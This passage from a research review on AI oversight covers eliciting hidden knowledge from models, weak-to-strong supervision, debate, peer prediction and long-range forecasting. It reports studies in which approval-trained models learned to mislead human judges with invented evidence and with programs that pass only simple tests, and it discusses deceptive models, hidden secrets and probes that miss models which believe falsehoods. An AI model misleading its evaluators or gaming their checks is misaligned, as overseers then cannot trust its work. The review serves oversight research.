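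*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists further problems with current oracles, including invented answers, vague answers and no way to verify that an answer reflects the activations. The wording of a question may also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is under evaluation or in real use, with the two options in both orders because the oracle may be biased toward the later one.

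If an oracle's answers are often wrong, a good estimate of its confidence would help. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate this, using four oracles and the secret-word task. When the auditor could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. Otherwise, the best measure was how often 20 sampled answers agreed, after tuning on five secret words the researchers already knew. The minister's staff could list possible figures for the risk of losing the grid, but they have no similar cases with known answers to tune on.

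It seems natural to train the oracle on the particular model that people want to examine. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tried this with Taboo models and found that it made the oracle worse at finding that model's secret. In the clearest case, they used models that gave helpful hints and had received only Taboo training:

| Model used to train the oracle | Oracle named the exact word | Oracle named the word or something close |
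|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These scores are much higher than Karvonen and colleagues' 21%, but the models and prompts differed, and pure Taboo training probably made the word easier to read. On models that refused to discuss the secret, all the oracles scored lower and closer together.

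Bersia and Gaintseva could find the word inside the oracle with linear probes even when the oracle didn't report it. Perhaps the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and never helped the oracle answer a question. If q affected nearly everything the advisory model did, an oracle trained on that model might also learn to leave out q, and its accurate answers to other questions would not reveal the omission. An oracle is itself a reporter trained on questions that people can check, so it could fail in the ways Christiano and colleagues described for the SmartVault.

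### Labels that fit together

Another approach asks the model to label a whole set of examples and looks for labels that make sense together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version internal coherence maximization. They give a set of labelled examples D the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

To calculate P(D), they hide each label in turn, ask the model how probable that label is given all the others, and add up the logarithms of these probabilities. If the model gives ten labels a 90% probability each, P(D) is about −1.1. If it gives them 50% each, P(D) is about −6.9. Labels would also be easy to predict if every example had the same one, so they subtract a penalty, I(D), for contradictions such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

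Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

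Wen and colleagues tested this method on Llama 3 models. It matched training on correct labels at judging answers to school mathematics problems and spotting common misconceptions. It did better than training on crowdworkers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. They also used labels produced by the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this version scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's usual human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

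The result most relevant to Christiano's argument comes from asking the model which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task people find hard. The method was right 80% of the time, the same as with correct labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%. So a model can itself produce better labels than people do. But the researchers could measure this only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

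The method fails when the intended concept isn't already salient to the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only to judge which poem was better. Its answers matched that preference no better than chance. "Leaves people well placed to flourish" might be a similar case. The model could apply a consistent idea of flourishing, perhaps the one most common in its training text, that differs from what the minister meant.

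*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) found that much simpler methods do nearly as well on the same datasets. Putting a few randomly labeled examples in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labeled ones. Using the model's own predictions as examples for the next round and removing contradictions recovered 83–100%. The random-label result suggests that, on these datasets, the model mostly needed to be shown what kind of task it was doing.

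They also found problems with the original comparison. In the test of common misconceptions, the rule for removing contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree, so one obvious answer could give away the others. A stray space at the end of the prompt may have lowered some baselines. In the blog task, a model given no examples scored about 75% with their prompts, not 65%, which leaves the method less room to improve on that baseline. They couldn't reproduce some of the original results with the published code. In one run, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

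Larger training sets further weakened the case for unsupervised methods. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by around ten percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to near chance. This is probably because a model can learn something new from a large set of correct labels, while unsupervised methods can only bring out knowledge the model already has. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test Wen and colleagues' method at the larger size.

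*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that making a model's answers more coherent improves the model when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. This condition seems plausible for school mathematics, but there is much less reason to assume it for the effects of an automated power grid in 2060.

### Tests designed to be less convenient

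Canavan and colleagues argued that the usual datasets are too easy for these methods. In those datasets, truth is the most noticeable difference between the examples, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They removed these advantages one at a time and tested several methods for finding truth without labels for the task on Llama 3.1 models. The methods included that of Burns and colleagues, repeated prompting with the model's own predictions, and a probe trained on easy questions.

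To add a distraction, researchers randomly marked one solution in each pair of solutions to mathematics problems as having a character's approval. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than two. In another test, researchers used a prompt about whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

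The second change matters for rare dangers. The researchers trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, all or 99% of which were safe, and then tested whether the methods could tell safe sequences from malicious ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. Only the probe trained on easy questions exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller. A ministry looking for signs that it is losing control of its grid would have the same difficulty, since almost all its examples would come from ordinary days.

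The last test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value statements, which have no agreed answer. Ideally, a method would be confident about the mathematics and neutral about the values. On a measure where 50% means equally confident about both, no method that lacked correct labels for the task reached 60%. This is a serious problem for questions about flourishing, which involve value as well as fact, because a confident answer might not mean that the model knows anything.

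Canavan and colleagues tried combining several probes, and supplementing unlabelled data with easy labelled questions. These methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. They warned that such failures can go unnoticed in real use, because people turn to unsupervised methods when they have no correct labels to test against.

### Knowledge that a developer suppressed

Researchers had planted the secrets in the experiments so far. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have at least some of the knowledge. The team wrote 90 test questions and collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored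 model, then had a different model check the facts.

They tried various techniques on two Qwen3 models, sampling ten answers to each question and counting a fact as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. Training the smaller model to be honest about unrelated subjects produced the largest gain, raising the share of facts recovered from 26% to 73%. Since the training contained nothing about the censored topics, the extra facts must have come from what the model already knew.

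Two prompting techniques also worked well. One put 16 questions with truthful answers earlier in the prompt, and the other had the model continue a transcript in which a censored AI answers first and an unbiased one follows. Both also worked on three larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No technique removed all the false statements. Having the model write the user's next message had worked very well on planted secrets, but here it made the answers less honest than the baseline. A technique's success on one kind of hidden knowledge is evidently a poor guide to its success on another.

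Some of the techniques may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty, since even filling the prompt with unrelated chat made the answers more honest. The team also preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones that they always refused. This helped to establish that the models knew the facts, but it also favored facts that were easier to elicit.

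Detecting false answers was easier than preventing them. The team showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate, which worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. But this method requires the model to recognize the answer as false. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes caught a model called the Liar 96–100% of the time but missed one called the Fanatic. A fanatic, in the ordinary sense of the word, believes the false things he says. If training had led the advisory model to believe that the grid was safe, a probe would have no hidden disagreement to detect.

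### From a secret word to q

The experiments show that people can sometimes get knowledge out of a model that it doesn't volunteer. A tool that only reported what an uninformed person would believe couldn't name the word "gold" after a refusal. The censored models show that this is also possible for facts that researchers didn't plant.

Extending these results to q is a much larger step. Experimenters must know the right answer to grade a tool's answer, so every secret in these studies is a word, an instruction or a fact that people already understand. Nobody can plant a concept that people don't have and then check whether a tool has described it correctly. These experiments therefore can't test for ontology mismatch, which may be the main obstacle with q.

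Known answers also help researchers set up the tools. Cywiński and colleagues used a separate set of examples to choose the opening phrases for the model to complete, and Karvonen and colleagues used one to choose between two wordings of their question. Even the method of Burns and colleagues finds a direction without showing which end means "true", so Canavan and colleagues used the correct labels to decide. The minister's staff would have to make these choices using other questions and assume that the same choices suit q.

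Even if a tool recovers 90% of planted secrets, that success rate may not carry over to q, because q may differ from these artificial examples.

Failures are more informative than successes. If a tool can't find the word "moon" in a model trained to hint at it, the staff have good reason not to rely on the tool for q.

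## Experiments with evaluators weaker than the model

In the last section's experiments, researchers mostly hid a fact inside a model. Researchers can also hide the answers from the evaluator. They choose a task whose answers they know, have a limited evaluator train or judge a more capable system without seeing those answers, and then check the results against them. The evaluator may be a small model, a person in a hurry, or a program that can take only one step of a long calculation.

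### Amplification on puzzles

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a rule shuffles 64 items, and the model has to predict where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. In the others, it has to work out a variable at the end of a chain of definitions, add up a function's values over every input that fits a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, or find the label of a group of linked points.

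A program took the place of the person. To find where an item ends up after 12 shuffles, the program asked the model where the item would be after six, and then where an item in that position would be after six more. The program could answer for two or three shuffles without the model, by looking up single shuffles. The model learned those answers first, which let the program answer for four to seven shuffles, then for eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

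Finding distances was less straightforward, because the program couldn't halve a route without knowing its midpoint. It took the model's suggestion for the next point on the route and compared it with a second suggestion or a random neighbouring point. If both were possible next steps, it kept the one the model estimated to be closer to the destination. The model could therefore improve even if it started with random guesses.

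The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification called the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, because a second model learned to imitate how the program split questions. Needing so few calls would matter a great deal if a person had to split the questions.

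However, the program was a weak evaluator with a perfect source of facts. Its questions reduced to facts it could look up, such as where one shuffle moves an item, and the software always gave it the right answer. The energy minister can't look up whether a neighbouring country would keep exporting power in a crisis. Even if her staff answered every subquestion correctly, they might have left out the one that mattered. The puzzles show that a model can learn something when there is a known way to break it into simpler questions, but Christiano's later worry was about knowledge like q, which may have no such breakdown.

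### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as the limited evaluator. They trained it on correct labels and then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. To estimate the best performance the student could reach, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels.

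They scored the student by the share of the gap between baseline and ceiling that it recovered, the same calculation as in the last section. If w is the small model's accuracy (the baseline), s the student's and c the ceiling, then

performance gap recovered = (s − w) / (c − w).

In an image-recognition test, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time. One student trained on the supervisor's labels reached 64.2%, and its copy trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the copy, or about 42% of the gap. A less capable student reached 60.7% and its copy reached 63.7%, a recovery of about 58%. The less capable student recovered a larger share despite its lower accuracy because the formula measures how much of a model's ability the weak labels brought out, and this student had less ability to bring out.

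The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered by training on weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
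| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the replies without the preferences |

The reward for confidence reduced the penalty for disagreeing with a label when the student was confident in its own answer. On the language questions, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this reward raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

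Using a chain of intermediate models, each supervising a slightly larger one, resembles iterated amplification. This improved the chess results, but it helped only a little in early language tests and not at all with preferences. Of the three tasks, preferences are the closest to a judgment about flourishing, and they gave the worst results.

A student model can be more accurate than its supervisor if it doesn't learn the supervisor's mistakes. When Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random, the student learned to ignore the errors and became much more accurate than its labels. When they built a supervisor whose errors the student could easily reproduce, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor.

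In their most extreme test, they added the supervisor's opinion to each question, either "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". The student could then match the supervisor's labels by repeating the opinion. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the reward for confidence. Both methods had depended on the supervisor being hard to imitate.

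In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but the supervisors were small models, whose errors the students had never learned to predict. Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic, because a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting people and could copy their errors more easily. They also noted that the students' training data probably included people's answers to similar questions, whereas knowledge beyond human ability would not appear in anyone's writing.

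When the student was much larger than its supervisor, longer training often raised its accuracy at first and then lowered it as the student picked up the supervisor's errors. By checking against correct answers and stopping when accuracy peaked, the researchers recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language questions and about five more on preferences. They called this cheating because someone who had only weak labels wouldn't know when to stop.

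Later researchers have kept the same design, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models are closer in size and when the student is more capable.

### Training on approval

A model's mistakes also matter less if people can spot them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on approval makes mistakes harder to spot, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. The programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a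 program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each. Training on live human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used automated substitutes. For the passages, they tried one reward model that imitated careful judges of such arguments and another that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests.

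| Task and reward | People's judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, careful judges | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the models became barely more accurate. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so neither group was being lazy.

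The trained models invented more convincing evidence and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the untrained ones sometimes defended one answer and ended up supporting the other. The trained models' programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and even incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One evaluator accepted as correct a program that passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

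As a check, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead. It became more accurate, and when it was wrong, it misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. They also tested a probe on the approval-trained model. The probe had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on this one. This is another reason to doubt that success with planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that wasn't planted.

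The study doesn't establish that the models knew their answers were wrong, since a small model may be mistaken and still have learned to argue well. The facts also weren't inaccessible in Christiano's sense, because someone with enough time could have read the passage or run all the tests. But the training produced no warning of a problem, and a developer who tracked only approval would have recorded an improvement in every row.

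### Hearing an argument before judging

Better arguments might help a judge if someone challenges them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. A judge who always agrees with the adviser is therefore right half the time.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts the early trials. In 2024 Khan and colleagues varied the strength of AI consultants and found that judges agreed more often with stronger ones, which made the judges less accurate. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of a consultant's correct answers and 35% of the incorrect ones, and is therefore right 75% of the time. If a more persuasive consultant raises those figures to 95% and 65%, the judge is right only 65% of the time. In debates, however, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Kenton and colleagues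 (2024) replaced the human judges with weak language models and compared debate, consultancy and direct answering over many tasks.

Later results have been mixed, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticized it, and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticisms as claims to check. Debate showed no benefit in two pairings of models, in which the critic was about as good as the judge and the judge checked the work much less often once it had a critic's opinion to rely on.

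Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. These judges could often check a criticism themselves, so they may have had little need for further rounds. The results don't refute the theory behind long debates, which are meant for arguments too large to check directly.

Whether the judge is a human or a model also matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2's raw accuracy as a judge rose from about 85% to 90% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%. Neither change is statistically strong (p = 0.044 and p = 0.068). The study also stresses recording what a judge believes before the debate, since a judge who answers correctly afterward may have already known the answer. If people and models respond to debate differently, cheap experiments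 with model judges may provide little evidence about how well the minister would do.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), advisers cooperated by working through their disagreement step by step, and the judge assessed the result. With one pair of advisers, this beat debate by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judges, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreed answer than to choose between two clever arguments. But both advisers could settle on the same convincing falsehood, the weakness Christiano saw in 2020 in his idea of questioning two models separately.

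### Oversight across a widening gap

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treats oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and gives both players Elo ratings, as in chess. In ordinary Elo, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in 11. Engels examines how much a chain of overseers could improve the weaker player's odds. In this chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

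For a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game about finding hidden traitors), 10.0% in a task about back doors in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The chances fell further for stronger systems. These figures are discouraging for iterated amplification, which also depends on each model helping to train a more capable successor, but they come from a theoretical model fitted to four games. The researchers could measure the ratings only because each game has a definite winner.

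### Scoring models against each other

Peer prediction needs neither correct answers nor a strong judge. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it from research on how to reward people for honest reports that nobody can verify. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. If the expert's estimates are P(t) and P(t | s), the model that gave answer s earns

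log P(t | s) − log P(t).

If the expert gives answer t a probability of 20% before reading s and 60% after, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability instead falls to 10%, the score is about −0.7. Honest, informative answers should score well because the other models are responding to the same facts.

Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem for this rule. If all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no model gains by lying while the rest are honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher average reward. They also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when beliefs differ, if the pool of models is large and varied enough. The theorems don't cover models that collude.

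To test the rule, they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using questions from subjects including mathematics, law and medicine. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than direct ratings from a model about 50 times larger than the expert.

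Peer prediction often worked better with a weak expert. Direct ratings became worse than guessing when the deceptive models were five to 20 times the size of the judge, whereas peer prediction still worked at size ratios above 100. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the truth alone depends more on the witness, so a misleading witness does more damage and loses more points.

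The method has two weaknesses that matter here. With one expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group, although results were better with a smaller expert. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Questions about flourishing seem closer to the humanities than to mathematics.

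Peer prediction may also give little reward for knowledge that only one model has. Suppose the minister's advisory model puts the risk of losing control of the grid at 12% because of q, while three other models lack q and report 2%. Seeing "12%" doesn't help an expert predict "2%". The advisory model might get a higher reward by reporting 2%, or by explaining why the others would report it. If all four models had q, their honest answers would support each other, but so would four identical answers that matched what the minister's staff expected to hear. The theorem guarantees that lying together can't get a higher reward than honesty, but not that training will find the honest equilibrium first.

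### If nobody ever checks the answer

Results conflict on whether a larger gap in ability makes oversight harder. It did in Engels's games and the chess puzzles, but larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language questions, and peer prediction worked better with weaker experts. The results differ partly because the studies measure different things. An overseer that can't beat a stronger opponent may still provide labels that elicit much of what a cooperative student knows. A score that separates honest from deceptive copies of a model may not identify the correct answer when all the models are honestly mistaken.

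The evidence is more consistent that predictable mistakes do the most damage. Students ignored random errors in their labels but copied errors they could predict, and approval training favoured programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to write. Both results fit the 2026 theorem about learnable mistakes. The minister's staff would probably make predictable mistakes, because a model trained on human writing would have learned a good deal about what officials overlook.

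The researchers also used correct answers for more than the final marking. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by trying several on questions with known answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge, which also requires such questions. The minister could use questions from other subjects, but she would have learned very little about how well peer prediction works in the humanities from its results in mathematics.

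Suppose her staff give yes-or-no labels to 100 questions about the grid and get 70 right. A model trained on their labels disagrees with them on 20. If the model is right on 15 of those, it gets 80 right overall, and they should trust it over themselves. If it is right on only five, it gets 60 right, and they should overrule it. In both cases the staff see the same 20 disagreements and believe the model is wrong on all of them.

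## How well forecasts hold up over long horizons

In the experiments so far, researchers already had the correct answers. With forecasts, the answers come later, often too late to use in training. Christiano left open whether long-term predictions might be accessible by transfer from short-term ones. Old forecasts provide some evidence, but much more of it is about forecasts made months ahead than decades ahead.

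### Scoring a forecast

Many forecasting studies use the Brier score, the same squared penalty that earlier encouraged a forecaster to report her true belief about snow. If f is the probability she gives an event, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, her score is

(f − x)².

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that parliament will pass an energy bill this year and a 30% chance that a power station will close. The bill passes and the station stays open. She scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on the bill and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on the station, an average of 0.065. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

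A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns against comparing these scores between sets of questions with different base rates (the share of events that happen). If 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who gives each a 5% chance scores 0.0475 without knowing which events are more likely than others. More can change in 25 years than in five, so base rates can differ between horizons. Scores may then get worse over longer horizons even if forecasters are just as good at picking out what will change.

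### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Old long-range forecasts that anyone can score are hard to find. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded forecasting research, points out that many were too imprecise to judge true or false. Even when a forecast was precise, the data needed to score it may be missing, or nobody may still be measuring the quantity reliably.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines a rare set of precise forecasts, collected in 1988 and 1997, whose 25-year outcomes were all known by 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would openly declare nuclear weapons, backed by a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various national borders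 would change through secession, force or negotiation.

| Subject and horizon | Changes that happened | Brier score, all forecasters | Brier score, specialists | Brier score from always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
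| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column is a demanding comparison, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often changes would happen. Even so, the nuclear specialists' score at 25 years was half the base-rate score. On borders, forecasters scored about a third better than the base rate at five and ten years, but only about 12% better at 25 years. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the other forecasters.

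*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports how reliably forecasters ranked events that happened above events that didn't. This measure, also used in the test with safe and malicious commands, doesn't depend on base rates. For nuclear weapons at 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and the other forecasters scored 0.89. For borders, the score was only 0.86 at five years, the easiest horizon.

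Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is much better defined than the causes of border changes. They also think someone might be able to reproduce the specialists' forecasts by asking a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it believes its survival is under threat. If so, the forecasts that held up best relied on knowledge that people could explain to each other, so they provide less support for trusting a quantity like the advisory model's q, which nobody can put into words.

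The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. They describe the questions as easy and the period as placid, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. When the researchers extended the trend in the scores, they found that border forecasts would become no better than answering 50% to every question shortly after 50 years.

Part of a long-range forecast is arithmetic. If an event has the same chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

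1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A constant 10% risk every five years compounds to about 41% over 25 years. Forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years mostly raised their later estimates by less than compounding requires. A model that had learned accurate five-year risks could avoid that mistake, which would be transfer from short horizons to long ones. But the calculation works only while the risk stays the same, and handing a power grid to an automated manager could change that risk.

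Rare disasters are especially hard to learn from. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out in that decade, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, with 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better).

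The energy minister would have the same trouble deciding between her staff's 2% and q's 12% for the chance of losing control of the grid. If the country still controls its grid after 30 years, the 2% forecast scores 0.0004 and the 12% forecast scores 0.0144, so her staff appear to have been right. But even if the true risk was 12%, the country would keep control 88% of the time.

### Language models over the next few months

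An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on an online forecasting platform, for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. All the questions had answers by September. Metaculus (2026) lists the next season from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, with new questions each week, so even the earliest questions look only about four months ahead.

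*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by someone who works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head contests. Wilson (2026) made a more direct comparison in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, scoring a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points.

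Language models are less accurate than some other forecasts, though. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best model on its own had a Brier score of 0.0946 over 4,974 questions, while a calibrated outside forecast scored 0.0757 (lower is better). Combining outside forecasts with the models' forecasts lowered the score to 0.0732, so the models added some useful information.

Results by horizon are less consistent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that forecasts by models and betting markets generally improved as an event approached. Some models beat the market at longer lead times, but the market did best shortly before the event because it responded faster to breaking news.

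In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), researchers trained two models and scored their forecasts, with higher scores being better. The smaller model scored 49.3 on short horizons and 43.7 on long ones, and the larger scored 56.4 and 52.3. But GLM-5.3, a comparison model, scored higher on long horizons (57.4) than on short ones (48.9). A longer horizon may not always make a forecast harder. A share price next week may depend mostly on passing news, while over a longer period it may depend more on how well the company does.

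Researchers can study longer horizons in a simulated world, where they don't have to wait for the answers. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses a world that advances in turns. Across nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.205 for questions about 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for questions about 210 turns ahead. The worst average was 0.287, at the fifth of the seven horizons. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than the models' average at either the fifth horizon or 210 turns. On questions with numerical answers, their error was almost five times as large at the longest horizon as at the shortest.

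That study used existing models. Researchers could test transfer directly by training a model only on 30-turn questions and then scoring it on 210-turn ones. Success would be encouraging, but a simulation's rules may stay fixed while politics and technology change.

Some evidence suggests that better forecasters can also predict further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which the best human forecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Training models to do better on short-range questions might extend their range in the same way, but 300 days is still much shorter than a horizon of 30 years.

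A fair test of a model's forecasts has to use events the model couldn't have read about. If its training text ends in January 2026, in October 2026 researchers can score it fairly only on forecasts up to about nine months ahead. Developers can rerun a forecasting system on old questions with only the information available at the time, but the underlying model has still learned from later text. To test a 30-year forecast properly, researchers would need a model trained only on text at least 30 years old. Such a model would have less to learn from, and researchers might learn little from its record about how well today's models can forecast the 2050s.

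### Estimating a long-term effect from early results

The minister has to compare the country's future with and without the handover. Only one of those futures will occur, and a forecasting tournament can score only the forecasts about that one.

Economists deal with this problem by running experiments on many people. If they assign a job-training programme at random, they can compare participants with people who didn't take part. They may still have to wait years to learn whether the programme improved people's careers. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to estimate the long-term effect sooner:

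1. Researchers take records of people whose short-term and long-term outcomes they know, and learn to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term ones.
2. They run an experiment and measure only the short-term outcomes.
3. They use the prediction from the first step to estimate each participant's long-term outcome, and then compare the average for people in the programme with the average for those outside it.

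The predicted long-term outcome is the surrogate index. In the simplest case, the estimated long-term effect is

γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + … + γₖdₖ,

where d₁ to dₖ are the programme's effects on k short-term outcomes, and each γ is the weight that the records give to that outcome in predicting the long-term one. For smaller school classes, for example, the d's might be the effects on mathematics and reading scores, and the long-term outcome might be whether pupils finish high school.

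The method's key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the programme affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes that researchers measured. Formally, once they know those outcomes and people's earlier characteristics, knowing who was in the programme does not help them predict the long-term outcome any better. Smaller classes might also make pupils more confident, which could raise their earnings without raising their test scores, and the index would then miss part of the effect. Using several short-term outcomes makes the assumption more plausible because together they probably capture more of the ways a programme works. The method also assumes that short-term outcomes predict the long-term one equally well in the records and in the experiment.

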